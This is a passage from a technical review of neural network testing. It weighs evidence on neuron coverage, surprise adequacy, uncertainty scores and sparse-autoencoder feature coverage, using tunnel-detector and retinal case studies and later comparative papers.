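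No image had a predicted class that differed from the class of its closest pattern. The paper interprets this result more favourably, as a sign that the network assigned classes according to patterns learned in training. However, the network computes its answer from the activations in this layer, so images with identical on-off patterns will usually get the same answer, right or wrong. The agreement shows that the network is consistent, including in the 720 cases where its answer was wrong.

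Ubotica's other use of the patterns was to show doctors training images similar to the patient's. For 318 of the diseased eyes that the network missed, the matching patterns came only from the healthy class, so the doctor would see healthy retinas that seemed to confirm the mistake.

### Coverage in the tunnel detector

For the tunnel network, the team measured a layer with 255 channels and averaged each channel over the whole image. Forty images covered 32,893 of the 129,540 cells for pairs of channels, or 25.4%. With 509 images, coverage rose only to 25.6%. Sahu and colleagues concluded that very few neurons were active for pedestrians or vehicles and that pruning would be a good next step. Pruning was attractive because the system had to process many video streams at once.

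One image would fill 32,385 cells, or 25% of the total. The additional cells show that only two channels changed state across the first 40 images, and three across all 509. The other 252 channels were always on or always off.

This almost complete lack of variation is less surprising given what the layer does. *YOLOv3* (2018), the paper that introduced the detector, describes an output with three boxes at each position in the image. Each box has four numbers for its location and size, one score for whether it contains an object, and 80 scores for different types of object. That makes 3 × (4 + 1 + 80) = 255 numbers per position, so the team almost certainly measured one of the detector's output layers.

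Most of the 80 object types never appear in a tunnel, so their scores should stay low however well the network uses its hidden layers. Averaging each channel over the layer's 32 × 52 = 1,664 positions removes more of the variation, because a distant pedestrian affects only a few of them. A channel could respond strongly to every pedestrian while its average stayed below zero. Low coverage of this layer is therefore very weak evidence that the rest of the network had unused capacity.

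It isn't clear whether ISSD followed the advice. The paper reports no size, speed or accuracy for a pruned tunnel network. fortiss' *Case study Smart Tunnel* attributes the lower cost per video stream to efficient use of Intel's Myriad X processors and doesn't mention pruning.

### Training the tunnel detector on noise

When the team disturbed the tunnel images, YOLOv3's confidence fell by 95% on average. Sensor noise can affect any camera in a tunnel, while snow and haze matter only near the entrances. ISSD trained three more models: Model A on ordinary images of pedestrians in tunnels, Model B on those images together with noisy ones, and Model C by training Model A for ten extra epochs on noisy images.

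| Disturbance | YOLOv3 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 95% | 95% | 93.8% | 92% |
| Poisson noise | 95% | 94.2% | 93% | 92.7% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 95% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Snow | 95% | 95% | 94% | 94.5% |
| Haze | 95% | 95% | 94% | 92.5% |
| Fog | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Even the best of these results is poor. A network that is 90% confident it sees a pedestrian would be about 7% confident after losing 92% of that confidence, and less than 5% confident after losing 95%. Neither would normally be enough to report a pedestrian. The same software also produced both the noisy training images and the test disturbances, so the small gains may not extend to noise from a real camera.

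The identical 95% losses for YOLOv3 suggest that the disturbances were too strong to be informative. Haze and fog had almost no effect in the traffic-sign example from *nn-dependability-kit*, but here they reduced performance as much as every other disturbance. The paper doesn't state how strong the disturbances were. Milder versions might have shown clearer differences between the models and the point at which each begins to fail.

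Sahu and colleagues report that training produced one model that handled weather better and another that handled sensor noise better, and that ISSD chose the second, Model C. The table doesn't show this trade-off, since Model C did better than Model B on five of the six disturbances, including haze and fog, and was only half a point worse on snow. Choosing Model C was reasonable, but the evidence for a more robust detector consists of improvements of half a point to three points on a scale where nearly all confidence was lost.

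### The comparison with the old tunnel system

ISSD's strongest results came from a direct comparison with its existing product, SPECTO, which used conventional image-processing algorithms instead of a neural network. Staff inspected 32 minutes of test video by hand and counted the events that each system should have reported.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicles detected, out of 97 | 78 | 97 |
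| Pedestrians detected, out of 186 | 180 | 186 |
| False alarms for vehicles | 25 | 9 |
| False alarms for pedestrians | 32 | 18 |
| Video streams handled at 10 frames per second | 6 | 11 |
| Cost of the machine | $2,400 | $2,400 |

The new system did much better on the outcomes that tunnel operators care about. It missed no events, while the old one had missed 25. False alarms fell from 57 to 27, and the hardware cost per stream fell from $400 to about $218. The new system also outperformed the old one in a working tunnel.

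However, the test was short. It contained nearly nine events a minute, so many of them probably came from the same few scenes. A perfect score on these 283 events therefore doesn't rule out failures in other tunnels or traffic conditions.

The comparison also can't show how much the dependability metrics contributed, because the new system differed from the old one in its algorithm, training data and hardware. An unmodified YOLOv3 might have produced most of the gain, especially since Sahu and colleagues mention that retraining it for the two classes brought no significant improvement. Running the unmodified network and Model A on the same 32 minutes of video would have largely settled the question.

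Neither project had a comparison team working without the metrics, and such a team might well have made the same decisions. Ubotica had to fit its network onto a chip inside a camera, and ISSD had to process many streams efficiently, so both had good reasons to consider pruning before anyone measured coverage. A tunnel engineer would also think of training on noisy images. The case for the metrics is strongest where they revealed something less obvious, such as the opposite effects of two kinds of noise on diseased and healthy eyes, although that finding led to no reported change in the network.

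### Two readings of low coverage

Both teams treated low neuron coverage as a reason to shrink the network, whereas Cheng et al. and Pei et al. treat it as a reason to find new test inputs. On their view, the teams should have looked for more varied retinal images and tunnel scenes before removing anything from the network.

Suppose 30 neurons in a layer stay off for every test image. If they do nothing useful, removing them saves time and does no harm. But perhaps five of them respond to a rare kind of bleeding that no test image contains. Removing those five would make the network worse at recognising it, but accuracy on the test set would not change. Measuring accuracy after pruning therefore can't show whether the neurons were useful unless the test set includes the rare cases.

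Software engineers face the same ambiguity with code that their tests never run. NASA's software handbook lists four explanations: a missing test, a missing requirement, code that nobody needs, and code intended for a different configuration. Engineers can usually tell which one applies by tracing the code to what the program is supposed to do. A neuron has no written requirement, so a developer has to find its purpose by experiment.

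The retinal figures give the spare-capacity reading some support. If the team used the same images throughout training, the fall in coverage from 64% to 34% must have come from changes in the network. Even so, the inactive neurons might have responded to cases that the images didn't include. The tunnel figures are harder to interpret. Adding 469 images barely changed coverage, but images from similar cameras in similar conditions might all activate the same few channels, and measuring coverage at an output layer would have kept it low anyway.

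Ubotica already had what it needed to test more directly whether low coverage indicates spare capacity. It could have pruned the networks from epoch 20, when coverage was high, and epoch 110, when coverage was low, by the same amount and retrained them in the same way. If low coverage does indicate spare capacity, the epoch 110 network should lose less accuracy. To test the other interpretation, the team could have collected unusual retinal images and checked whether they activated the silent neurons before deciding to remove any.

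## Does raising neuron coverage improve a network?

If low neuron coverage means that a team needs new inputs, then retraining on inputs that raise coverage should produce a better network than retraining on the same number of inputs that leave coverage unchanged. Pei and colleagues did not make this comparison in their retraining experiment.

### Coverage and robustness across 100 networks

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers with 14 architectures, some on handwritten digits and some on small colour photographs. They attacked each network with three methods. For each method, they added the successful adversarial images to the network's training data and retrained it, which produced 75 more networks. They then calculated 25 measures, including eight of test coverage.

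Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer. Higher scores are better. They compared it with coverage using Kendall's rank correlation:

rank correlation = share of pairs ranked in the same order − share ranked in the opposite order

This is closely related to decision accuracy. Without ties, a decision accuracy of 50% gives a correlation of 0, and 80% gives 0.6.

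When all the networks ran the same test images, networks with higher neuron coverage tended to have slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. A team that always chose the network with higher coverage would therefore pick the more robust of two networks only about 36% to 42% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Pei and colleagues proposed using coverage to compare inputs for one network, so this result doesn't directly test their proposal.

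In a more relevant test, Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial images raised coverage with how much robustness changed after retraining. The only significant correlation was on the colour photographs, where larger rises in top-k neuron coverage went with smaller improvements in the CLEVER score.

Some outcome measures were more closely related to robustness. On the colour photographs, networks that preserved or improved their accuracy after retraining also tended to gain more robustness, with moderate correlations. Dong and colleagues suggest using these measures as a quick way to estimate robustness, since a single CLEVER score can take 12 hours to calculate. But the link did not appear for handwritten digits, and several other correlations changed between architectures.

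The study could also have missed a weak benefit from coverage. It had 42 retrained networks for digits and 33 for photographs, so a true correlation of 0.2 could easily have failed to reach significance. Because every added image was adversarial, the study doesn't show what would have happened with equally difficult images that left coverage unchanged.

### Failing images with and without new coverage

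Yang, Shi and colleagues made that comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They repeated a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, who had used the fuzzer DeepHunter to add coverage-raising images to training sets. In the earlier study, an image qualified if the original network misclassified it and it raised that network's coverage. Yang and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because developers normally test the latest version. Their procedure was:

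1. Split the training data into several parts.
2. Randomly alter the images in one part, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them.
3. Keep an altered image if the current network misclassifies it and it raises that network's coverage.
4. Add these images to the training data and retrain the current network.
5. Measure the new network's quality, then repeat the process with the next part of the data.

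They then ran a second version that kept only misclassified images that did not raise coverage. Both versions used misclassified images for training, so comparing them tests whether coverage identifies the more useful ones.

Yang and colleagues compared the resulting networks on 11 measures of robustness, such as how many adversarial images fooled them and how visible the changes in those images were. No difference was statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if coverage has no effect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. Even the lowest is unremarkable, because the smallest p-value from 11 independent tests would average about 0.08 if no real differences existed.

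This is the most direct evidence against using coverage to choose training images, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit. The paper doesn't report how large the differences were or whether both versions added the same number of images. If far fewer images raised coverage, each may have improved the network more.

Retraining on altered images also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary images (p = 0.002), whether the altered images came from DeepHunter or from gradient attacks, which use the network's weights to calculate a harmful change to each pixel. Pei and colleagues, by contrast, had reported gains of 1–3%. One likely reason for the difference is that they added only 100 images to 60,000, while Yang and colleagues added altered versions of the whole training set in this part of their study.

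Gradient attacks found significantly more failures than DeepHunter, but the two methods found different failures. Networks retrained with gradient attacks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024), so a team that tests only with gradient attacks would miss some weaknesses. This is a good reason to try several kinds of alteration, but it is weak evidence that coverage helps, because Yang and colleagues did not run DeepHunter with its coverage rule switched off.

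To isolate the effect of coverage on the search, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a reward for higher neuron coverage to a gradient attack. They found that the reward made the attack worse at producing adversarial images, as Yang and colleagues describe. This agrees with Pei and colleagues' own experiment.

### More coverage from almost any input

Some networks reach full neuron coverage with very few inputs. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, needed only two images to activate every neuron in the digit classifier LeNet-1 at a threshold of zero. They then found many more failures, but coverage could not guide that search because it was already at 100%.

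A higher threshold leaves more room for coverage to increase. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* reports that the same test images gave a 54-layer network 99.95% coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9.

Finer criteria leave more to cover, but ordinary images cover it too. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, supplied the comparison missing from Ma and colleagues' experiment, using a network for colour photographs:

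| Test set | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same images plus 5,000 adversarial ones | 63.83% |
| The same images plus 5,000 more ordinary ones | 64.50% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did, so a team cannot infer from a rise in coverage that it has found difficult inputs.

Chen and colleagues then removed the effect of test-set size by building sets of exactly 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, each a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They did this for nine combinations of network and dataset, including some for driving and speech recognition. In general, neuron coverage and its finer versions did not have even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that the network got wrong.

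Surprise coverage did better. It measures how far each input's activations are from those in the training data, and how much of the range of distances a test set covers. One version had at least a moderate correlation with errors or adversarial inputs in more than half of the combinations. Activations therefore contain some information about errors, though counting active neurons captures little of it. But Chen and colleagues found surprise coverage unstable and awkward to configure.

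Li and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for the weakness of the older criteria. Dong and colleagues report that Li's team found adversarial images spread throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's activity. For example, a neuron might output 1.5 both for an image that the network classifies correctly and for one that it gets wrong. Once the first image has covered that part of the neuron's range, the second adds no coverage, even though it exposes a fault.

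### Why retraining is not like fixing a bug

When a test exposes a fault in an ordinary program, a programmer can edit the faulty lines without changing the rest. Yang and colleagues mention evidence that, even for ordinary programs, code coverage may only weakly indicate how well a set of tests finds faults.

A programmer can fix a bug by editing the faulty line of code, but retraining a neural network adjusts weights throughout it to reduce its average error on old and new images together. This may correct some answers and make others wrong, and Dong and colleagues suggest that the result can amount to a new model. The fall in accuracy on ordinary images fits this explanation.

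The comparison between a neuron and a line of code is also weak because a line that doesn't run has no effect on the program's output, while a neuron that counts as off can still influence the network's answer (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*). With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a neuron whose output is 0.7 counts as off but still passes that number to the next layer.

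### Coverage of a whole layer

Yuan and colleagues conclude that testers need a better criterion. They argue that a layer is the smallest unit worth measuring, because its neurons process features of the input together. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's outputs vary across a test set.

It uses the variance of each neuron's output, which measures how far the output spreads around its average, and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how much their outputs rise and fall together. These numbers form a square table with one row and one column per neuron:

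NLC of a layer = sum of the table's values, ignoring minus signs ÷ (number of neurons)<sup>2</sup>

The network's NLC is the sum of its layers' NLCs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two test inputs give the outputs (1, 1) and (3, 3). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the layer's NLC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. If the outputs were (1, 1) and (9, 9), it would be 16. The older measure, neuron coverage, would be 100% in both cases at a threshold of zero.

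In tests on nine networks for images and text, Yuan and colleagues found that NLC was higher for more diverse test sets and for those that revealed more errors. Searches guided by NLC also found more varied errors and produced more natural-looking inputs. These results concern the quality of tests, so they don't establish that retraining on high-NLC inputs improves a network.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a team adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger test set includes both original inputs.

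Yuan and colleagues address this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5. If they come last, the calculation ignores them and the score is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

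These faults matter most to someone who wants a score for a finished test set. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still help software search for new tests. Their more serious objection is that Yuan and colleagues judge a coverage criterion by whether it gives higher scores to more diverse test sets. A set of varied but easy images may reveal no errors.

Causal coverage, another recent proposal, looks at the connections between neurons. Software runs statistical tests on the neurons' outputs to see which connections have a detectable effect:

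causal coverage = connections whose effect the tests detect ÷ all connections examined

A test set scores well if it varies the network's activity enough to reveal how neurons influence one another.

### Errors and harmless changes in language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested both newer criteria and several older ones on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Their models had 12 million to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. They measured the quality of test sets and did not retrain any model on the failures they found.

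They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then made small changes to words or letters. Some changes caused an error, such as turning "medicine" into "medicwne" in one question. Others, such as turning "How" into "Htow", left the model's answer unchanged. Ren and colleagues added 5,000 texts of one kind or the other to the original set and measured the rise in coverage. The table averages their results over three types of transformer:

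| Criterion | Rise from harmless changes | Rise from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Boundary | 20.6 points | 20.6 points |
| Strong activation | 20.6 points | 21.2 points |
| Causal | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

The average extra rise from errors is 0.32% in the paper's abstract and 0.28% in its results section. The paper's individual results give an average of 0.23 percentage points, with a rise of 4.8 points for errors and 4.6 for harmless changes. The exact figure matters little because harmless changes account for about 95% of the rise.

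The extra rise was still statistically significant for four of the five criteria in the table in all three types of transformer. The difference was clearest for neuron coverage in decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time. Coverage there rose by 4.1 points with errors and 1.9 points with harmless changes. Causal coverage also rose more with errors every time, but always by half a point or less. NLC did not reliably distinguish errors from harmless changes. It usually fell when Ren and colleagues added either kind of text, and the version that ignores score-lowering inputs showed no significant difference.

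The activity measurement may have hidden some of the effect. It averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, so a strong response to one misspelled word could almost disappear.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Supporters of coverage can reply that it is meant to show whether a test set is varied, not to recognise errors. Ren and colleagues tested this by comparing the original 5,000 texts with two repetitive sets, each made by taking a small sample of the originals and adding many slightly altered copies. One repetitive set was the same size as the original set and the other was larger. They expected the original set to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger repetitive set and then the smaller one.

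They report this order in 26 of 33 cases for classification, and in 44 of 56 when they include translation and summarisation. But their tables contain only 55 cases, and they count one as following this order even though it has 0.479 for the original set and 0.481 for the larger repetitive one. The corrected total is 43 of 55.

Many of the remaining failures concern the order of the two repetitive sets, and it is debatable whether more near-copies make a set more diverse. Comparing the original set with the larger repetitive one is more informative, because extra texts would normally raise coverage. The original set scored higher in 51 of 55 cases, including all five for the original version of NLC. Coverage therefore responds to variety, and can do so strongly enough to outweigh a difference in size.

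Coverage also depended on class balance. A set with 2,500 texts from each of two classes had higher coverage than one with 5,000 texts from a single class in 31 of 33 cases.

This has some use, but a team with labelled data can count the examples in each class and find near-copies by comparing the texts directly. Coverage would be more useful for a large, unlabelled collection where the repetition is less obvious. Even there, variety doesn't guarantee better training data, as Cody and colleagues found with rotated digits.

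### A search that found more failures

The best result for coverage in Ren and colleagues' study came from generating new tests. They altered 1,000 texts to produce 10,000 new ones, with changes such as substituting synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided searches, if an altered text raised coverage, the software returned it to the queue for further changes.

| Search | Failures in 10,000 texts | Extra time |
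|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | none |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures, which could easily be due to chance. The three criteria together raised the failure rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 3.35%, but its abstract and results both give 4.56. In translation and summarisation, the combined search also lowered a standard score for output quality by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes. However, it took more than two extra hours.

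The gain may come from repeated changes to the same text rather than from coverage itself. The guided searches could make such changes, whereas the random search altered only the starting texts. A text with several changes is more likely to make a model fail, and may no longer have the same meaning. Using three criteria gives a text more chances to return to the queue, which could explain why the search that used all three found the most failures. A fairer comparison would return the same number of texts to the queue at random.

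At the random search's failure rate, a team would need about 2,900 more texts to find the 456 extra failures. If its software can generate and check those texts in 265 seconds, the team could find as many failures without measuring coverage.

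## Which measure best chooses the next training data?

A team usually has more new data than it can afford to label. Suppose it has 100,000 new photographs and can pay to label 1,000 of them. Small training runs can compare a few data recipes, but the team can't try every set of 1,000 photographs, so it needs a score that it can calculate for each photograph before paying to label it. A team that uses a language model to write new training examples has a similar choice to make, but about what the examples should cover.

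In *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), Song, Borg and colleagues worked with engineers at Axis Communications, whose software counts people in places such as shopping malls, to rank 12 research questions. A question similar to this one, "How to test the dataset?", came first. The researchers then searched 180 published studies for answers, but only five suited the company's work with images, and none fully met its needs.

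Researchers use the same scores for test prioritisation and active learning. Test prioritisation aims to rank inputs that the network gets wrong ahead of the rest, so that testers find errors early. Active learning aims to label the inputs that will improve the network most when it trains on them. A score can work well for one purpose and poorly for the other. For example, a badly blurred photograph may well cause an error but teach the network little. Cody and colleagues found that their hardest rotated digits made poor training data.

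### Uncertainty in the network's answer

A classifier gives each class a probability, and an uncertainty score turns these probabilities into a single number. Three common scores are:

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

entropy = −(sum over classes of p × log<sub>2</sub> p)

DeepGini = 1 − (sum over classes of p<sup>2</sup>)

Entropy and DeepGini rise with uncertainty, while the margin shrinks. DeepGini is the chance that two labels drawn at random using the network's probabilities would differ.

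The scores don't always agree about which image to label first:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

A team with money for one label would choose A if it used margin, because cat and dog are almost tied. It would choose B if it used entropy or DeepGini, because B's probability is spread over more classes. The highest probability alone, an even simpler score, is the same for A and B. All these measures rank C last, which would be a mistake if C were a photograph of a wolf that the network confidently calls a cat.

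### Surprise compared with the training data

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, tried to catch such cases by comparing a new input's activations with those from training. Their distance-based version, which works only for classifiers, has four steps:

1. Record the activations that each training input produces in the chosen neurons.
2. Run the new input and note the class the network predicts.
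3. Find the training input of that class with the most similar activations, and measure the distance to it.
4. Starting from that training input, measure the distance to the nearest training input of any other class.

surprise = distance in step 3 ÷ distance in step 4

Suppose the network classifies a new picture as a car. The nearest training car is 3 units away, and that car is 6 units from the nearest training face, so the picture's surprise is 3/6, or 0.5. A picture 6 units from the same car would score 1. Dividing by the distance to another class makes the same shift raise surprise more where the classes are close together.

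Kim, Feldt and Yoo preferred a set of inputs that ranges from familiar to surprising, which gives high surprise coverage. They did not recommend taking only the most surprising inputs, since a traffic sign would count as surprising for an animal classifier without being a useful test.

To test the idea, the researchers trained networks for five more epochs on 100 adversarial or artificially altered images. They drew the images at random from the lowest quarter, half or three-quarters of the surprise range, or from the whole range. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. In the example they highlight, a digit classifier's accuracy on one kind of adversarial image was 15.60% after training on the least surprising images and 28.69% after training on the whole range. The paper calls this an increase of 77.5%, though its figures give 84%. The better network still misclassified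 more than 70% of the images.

This evidence for choosing by surprise is weaker than it looks, because drawing 100 images at random from the whole range of surprise is almost the same as drawing them at random from all the altered images. So Kim, Feldt and Yoo showed that a team shouldn't choose only unsurprising images, but they didn't show that choosing by surprise beats choosing at random.

### Which scores find errors?

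Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, made a much larger comparison of 39 ways of ranking inputs on four tasks. They trained 100 networks for each task because chance in training can change how the methods rank.

They judged each ranking by the average percentage of faults detected:

score = 1 − (sum of the errors' positions) ÷ (inputs × errors) + 1 ÷ (2 × inputs)

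If a ranking of ten images puts the only two errors first and third, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. A perfect ranking would score 90%, and a random one about 50%. The maximum falls as errors become more common, because they fill more of the ranking. The colour-photograph networks got about 31% of images wrong, so no ranking could score much above 85%.

| Ranking by | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs | Film reviews | Time for digits |
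|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6% | 41.3% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
| Highest probability, lowest first | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Margin | 98.2% | 86.3% | 70.6% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |

The uncertainty scores performed best on every task and took a fraction of the time the other measures took. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and the plain highest probability. All four uncertainty scores must rank the film reviews in the same order, because there are only two classes (positive and negative) and every score depends on how far the larger probability is above one half.

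Neuron coverage scored 26.5% on film reviews, much worse than chance, so reversing the order would give 73.5%, as good as any uncertainty score. Reviews that activated few neurons were evidently the ones the network got wrong. But a team couldn't rely on the reversed rule either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that ranking inputs with the most active neurons first scored 28% on encyclopaedia entries and 67% on photographs of house numbers. The number of active neurons can help predict errors, but a team would need labels to find out whether a high or low count indicates them.

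Li, Chen and colleagues compared 22 existing ranking methods on six datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. Margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8, as good as any of the newer, more elaborate methods and far better than those based on coverage (13.6 at best) or surprise (12.6 at best). The comparison probably understates how well surprise works, because they ranked inputs by surprise coverage, which deliberately includes unsurprising inputs, and not by surprise itself. In Weiss and Tonella's study, surprise coverage scored only about 65% on digits, while raw surprise scored 92.5%.

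The best method overall was a new one that combines uncertainty with something close to surprise. For each class, it finds the training examples whose activations are nearest to the new input's, then calculates two scores:

ambiguity = estimated probability of the strongest rival class ÷ estimated probability of the predicted class

atypicality = 1 ÷ density of the predicted class's training examples around the input

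Ambiguity is high for a picture halfway between cats and dogs, and atypicality is high for the wolf that resembles no cat in the training data. A weighted average of the two rescaled measures came first in 14 of the 18 tests and second in the other four. It scored 1 to 5 points higher than entropy on ordinary data and up to 16 points higher on adversarial images.

Weiss and Tonella avoided adversarial images because they thought these favoured DeepGini. An attack that stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer leaves the right answer a close second, which makes the network look uncertain. In Li, Chen and colleagues' tests, however, DeepGini did no better than chance on adversarial images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, probably because some attacks continue until the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence. Uncertainty scores are therefore a good default for ordinary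 data, but they are a poor defence against deliberate attacks.

### Which scores improve retraining?

A team choosing training data needs to know how accurate the network will be after retraining. To test this, Weiss and Tonella split each test set in two, used a score to select examples from one part, added them to the training data, and measured the retrained network's accuracy on the other part. For comparison, they also selected the same number of examples at random, which many earlier studies had not done.

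The table shows accuracy on mixtures of ordinary and corrupted examples, where the choice of data mattered most:

| Examples added | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 72.2% | 64.7% | 80.3% |
| Random | 95.5% | 75.2% | 65.7% | 81.5% |
| Highest DeepGini | 96.4% | 76.5% | 66.2% | 81.8% |
| Highest distance-based surprise | 96.3% | 76.6% | 66.0% | 81.9% |
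| Highest k-multisection coverage, k = 2 | 93.7% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 81.4% |

Adding randomly chosen examples provided most of the improvement. Choosing them with DeepGini instead added another 0.4 to 1.3 points, making the total gain from the new labels about a third to three-fifths larger. That is worthwhile for a score that takes a second to compute. Surprise did equally well here, with no significant difference from the uncertainty scores, so the main reason to prefer uncertainty in active learning is its speed.

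K-multisection coverage did worse than random selection on all four tasks. On digits, the network retrained on the images it selected was no more accurate than the original. On ordinary data, which had few unusual images, none of the scores shown beat random selection by more than about 0.3 points.

Uncertainty scores also have limits that a better formula would not remove. They rate each input separately, so the 1,000 most uncertain photographs might include 300 of the same foggy junction. They can also only rank inputs that already exist, so they don't show a team that plans to generate new examples what is missing from its data.

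### Coverage of learned features

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify what is missing by measuring coverage inside a language model. Its measure is like neuron coverage, but it counts learned features instead of neurons.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents a layer's activations with many more numbers, nearly all of them zero. Li, Wu and colleagues applied one to a layer halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each token, the layer produces 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies these by a table of weights to get 65,536 feature activations, sets all but the 20 largest to zero, and approximates the original 4,096 numbers from those 20. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers. Because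 only 20 features can describe any token, each feature tends to respond to one recognisable pattern.

The method then works as follows:

1. For each feature, collect the ten passages that activate it most. Ask another language model to describe what they have in common and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
2. Run a large reference dataset through the model and record which relevant features it activates. One strong response anywhere in one text is enough.
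3. Do the same for the team's starting data. The missing features are those that occur in the reference data but not here.
4. For each missing feature, ask a language model to write some texts from the description. Use the autoencoder to pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that does so weakly.
5. Show the language model both texts as a good and a bad example, and ask it for more.
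6. Keep the new texts that activate the feature, and add the best to the training data.

Suppose the task is to detect toxic messages and the autoencoder has only five features:

| Feature responds to | In reference data | Relevant | In starting data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | yes | yes | yes | covered |
| Insults | yes | yes | yes | covered |
| Cheating in exams | yes | yes | no | missing |
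| Threats | yes | yes | no | missing |
| The word "According" | yes | no | no | ignored |

feature activation coverage = relevant features that the dataset activates ÷ relevant features that the reference data activates

The starting data has a coverage of 2/4, or 50%. Another hundred messages about theft would not change this, and neither would a message that began with "According". One message asking how to cheat in an exam would raise it to 75%. The real autoencoder had features for theft, cheating and the word "According". The cheating feature led to a generated request for help with a story about students who cheat.

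Li, Wu and colleagues' published coverage figures seem to count only missing features. For toxicity detection, they found 214 such features and report 81.8% coverage for the generated data, which is 175 out of 214. Counted this way, the message about cheating in the toy example would score 1/2.

### Does feature coverage predict better training?

Across datasets generated by different methods, coverage correlated at 0.95 with performance at detecting toxic messages (0.93 in the paper's appendix). On the other tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.72 for following instructions to 0.88 for controlling how much a model flatters its users. Common measures of variety in wording did much worse. For instance, the number of distinct words correlated negatively with performance at detecting toxic messages.

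These correlations are strong, but the datasets differed in many ways besides coverage. The new method was built to fill the gaps that the measure counts, so its dataset was bound to score well on coverage. If its examples were better for some other reason, the correlation would still be strong.

In the most striking result, which concerns instruction following, a model trained on 2,000 generated examples beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 21.3% of the time, about as often as a model trained on 300,000 examples from a rival method, MAGPIE. Li, Wu and colleagues took MAGPIE's result from its own paper without rerunning it, so differences in training may have affected the comparison. When they trained a model on 2,000 MAGPIE examples, it won only 6.7% of the time. The new method uses fewer training examples but doesn't save total effort, because it requires a reference dataset and an autoencoder trained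 on about 711,000 queries, and it rejects many candidate texts.

Li, Wu and colleagues ran a better test of coverage by keeping the number of examples fixed. They generated sets of 200 examples for toxicity detection that targeted 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. Performance rose with each increase in coverage, so dataset size can't explain the gain. Adding examples without covering more features helped only slightly. But 200 examples about 60 features will be more repetitive than 200 examples about 200 features, so any method that made the texts less repetitive might have produced some of the same gain.

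They also compared other ways of choosing what to generate, with the same number of examples for each. A detector scores higher in the table if it catches toxic messages without flagging harmless ones. Random guessing would score about 7%, because 7.3% of the test messages were toxic.

| Data used | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0% |
| Examples for under-represented groups of similar activations | 45.6% |
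| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.6% |
| Examples for random autoencoder features | 50.6% |
| Examples from the best rival method, SynAlign | 58.8% |
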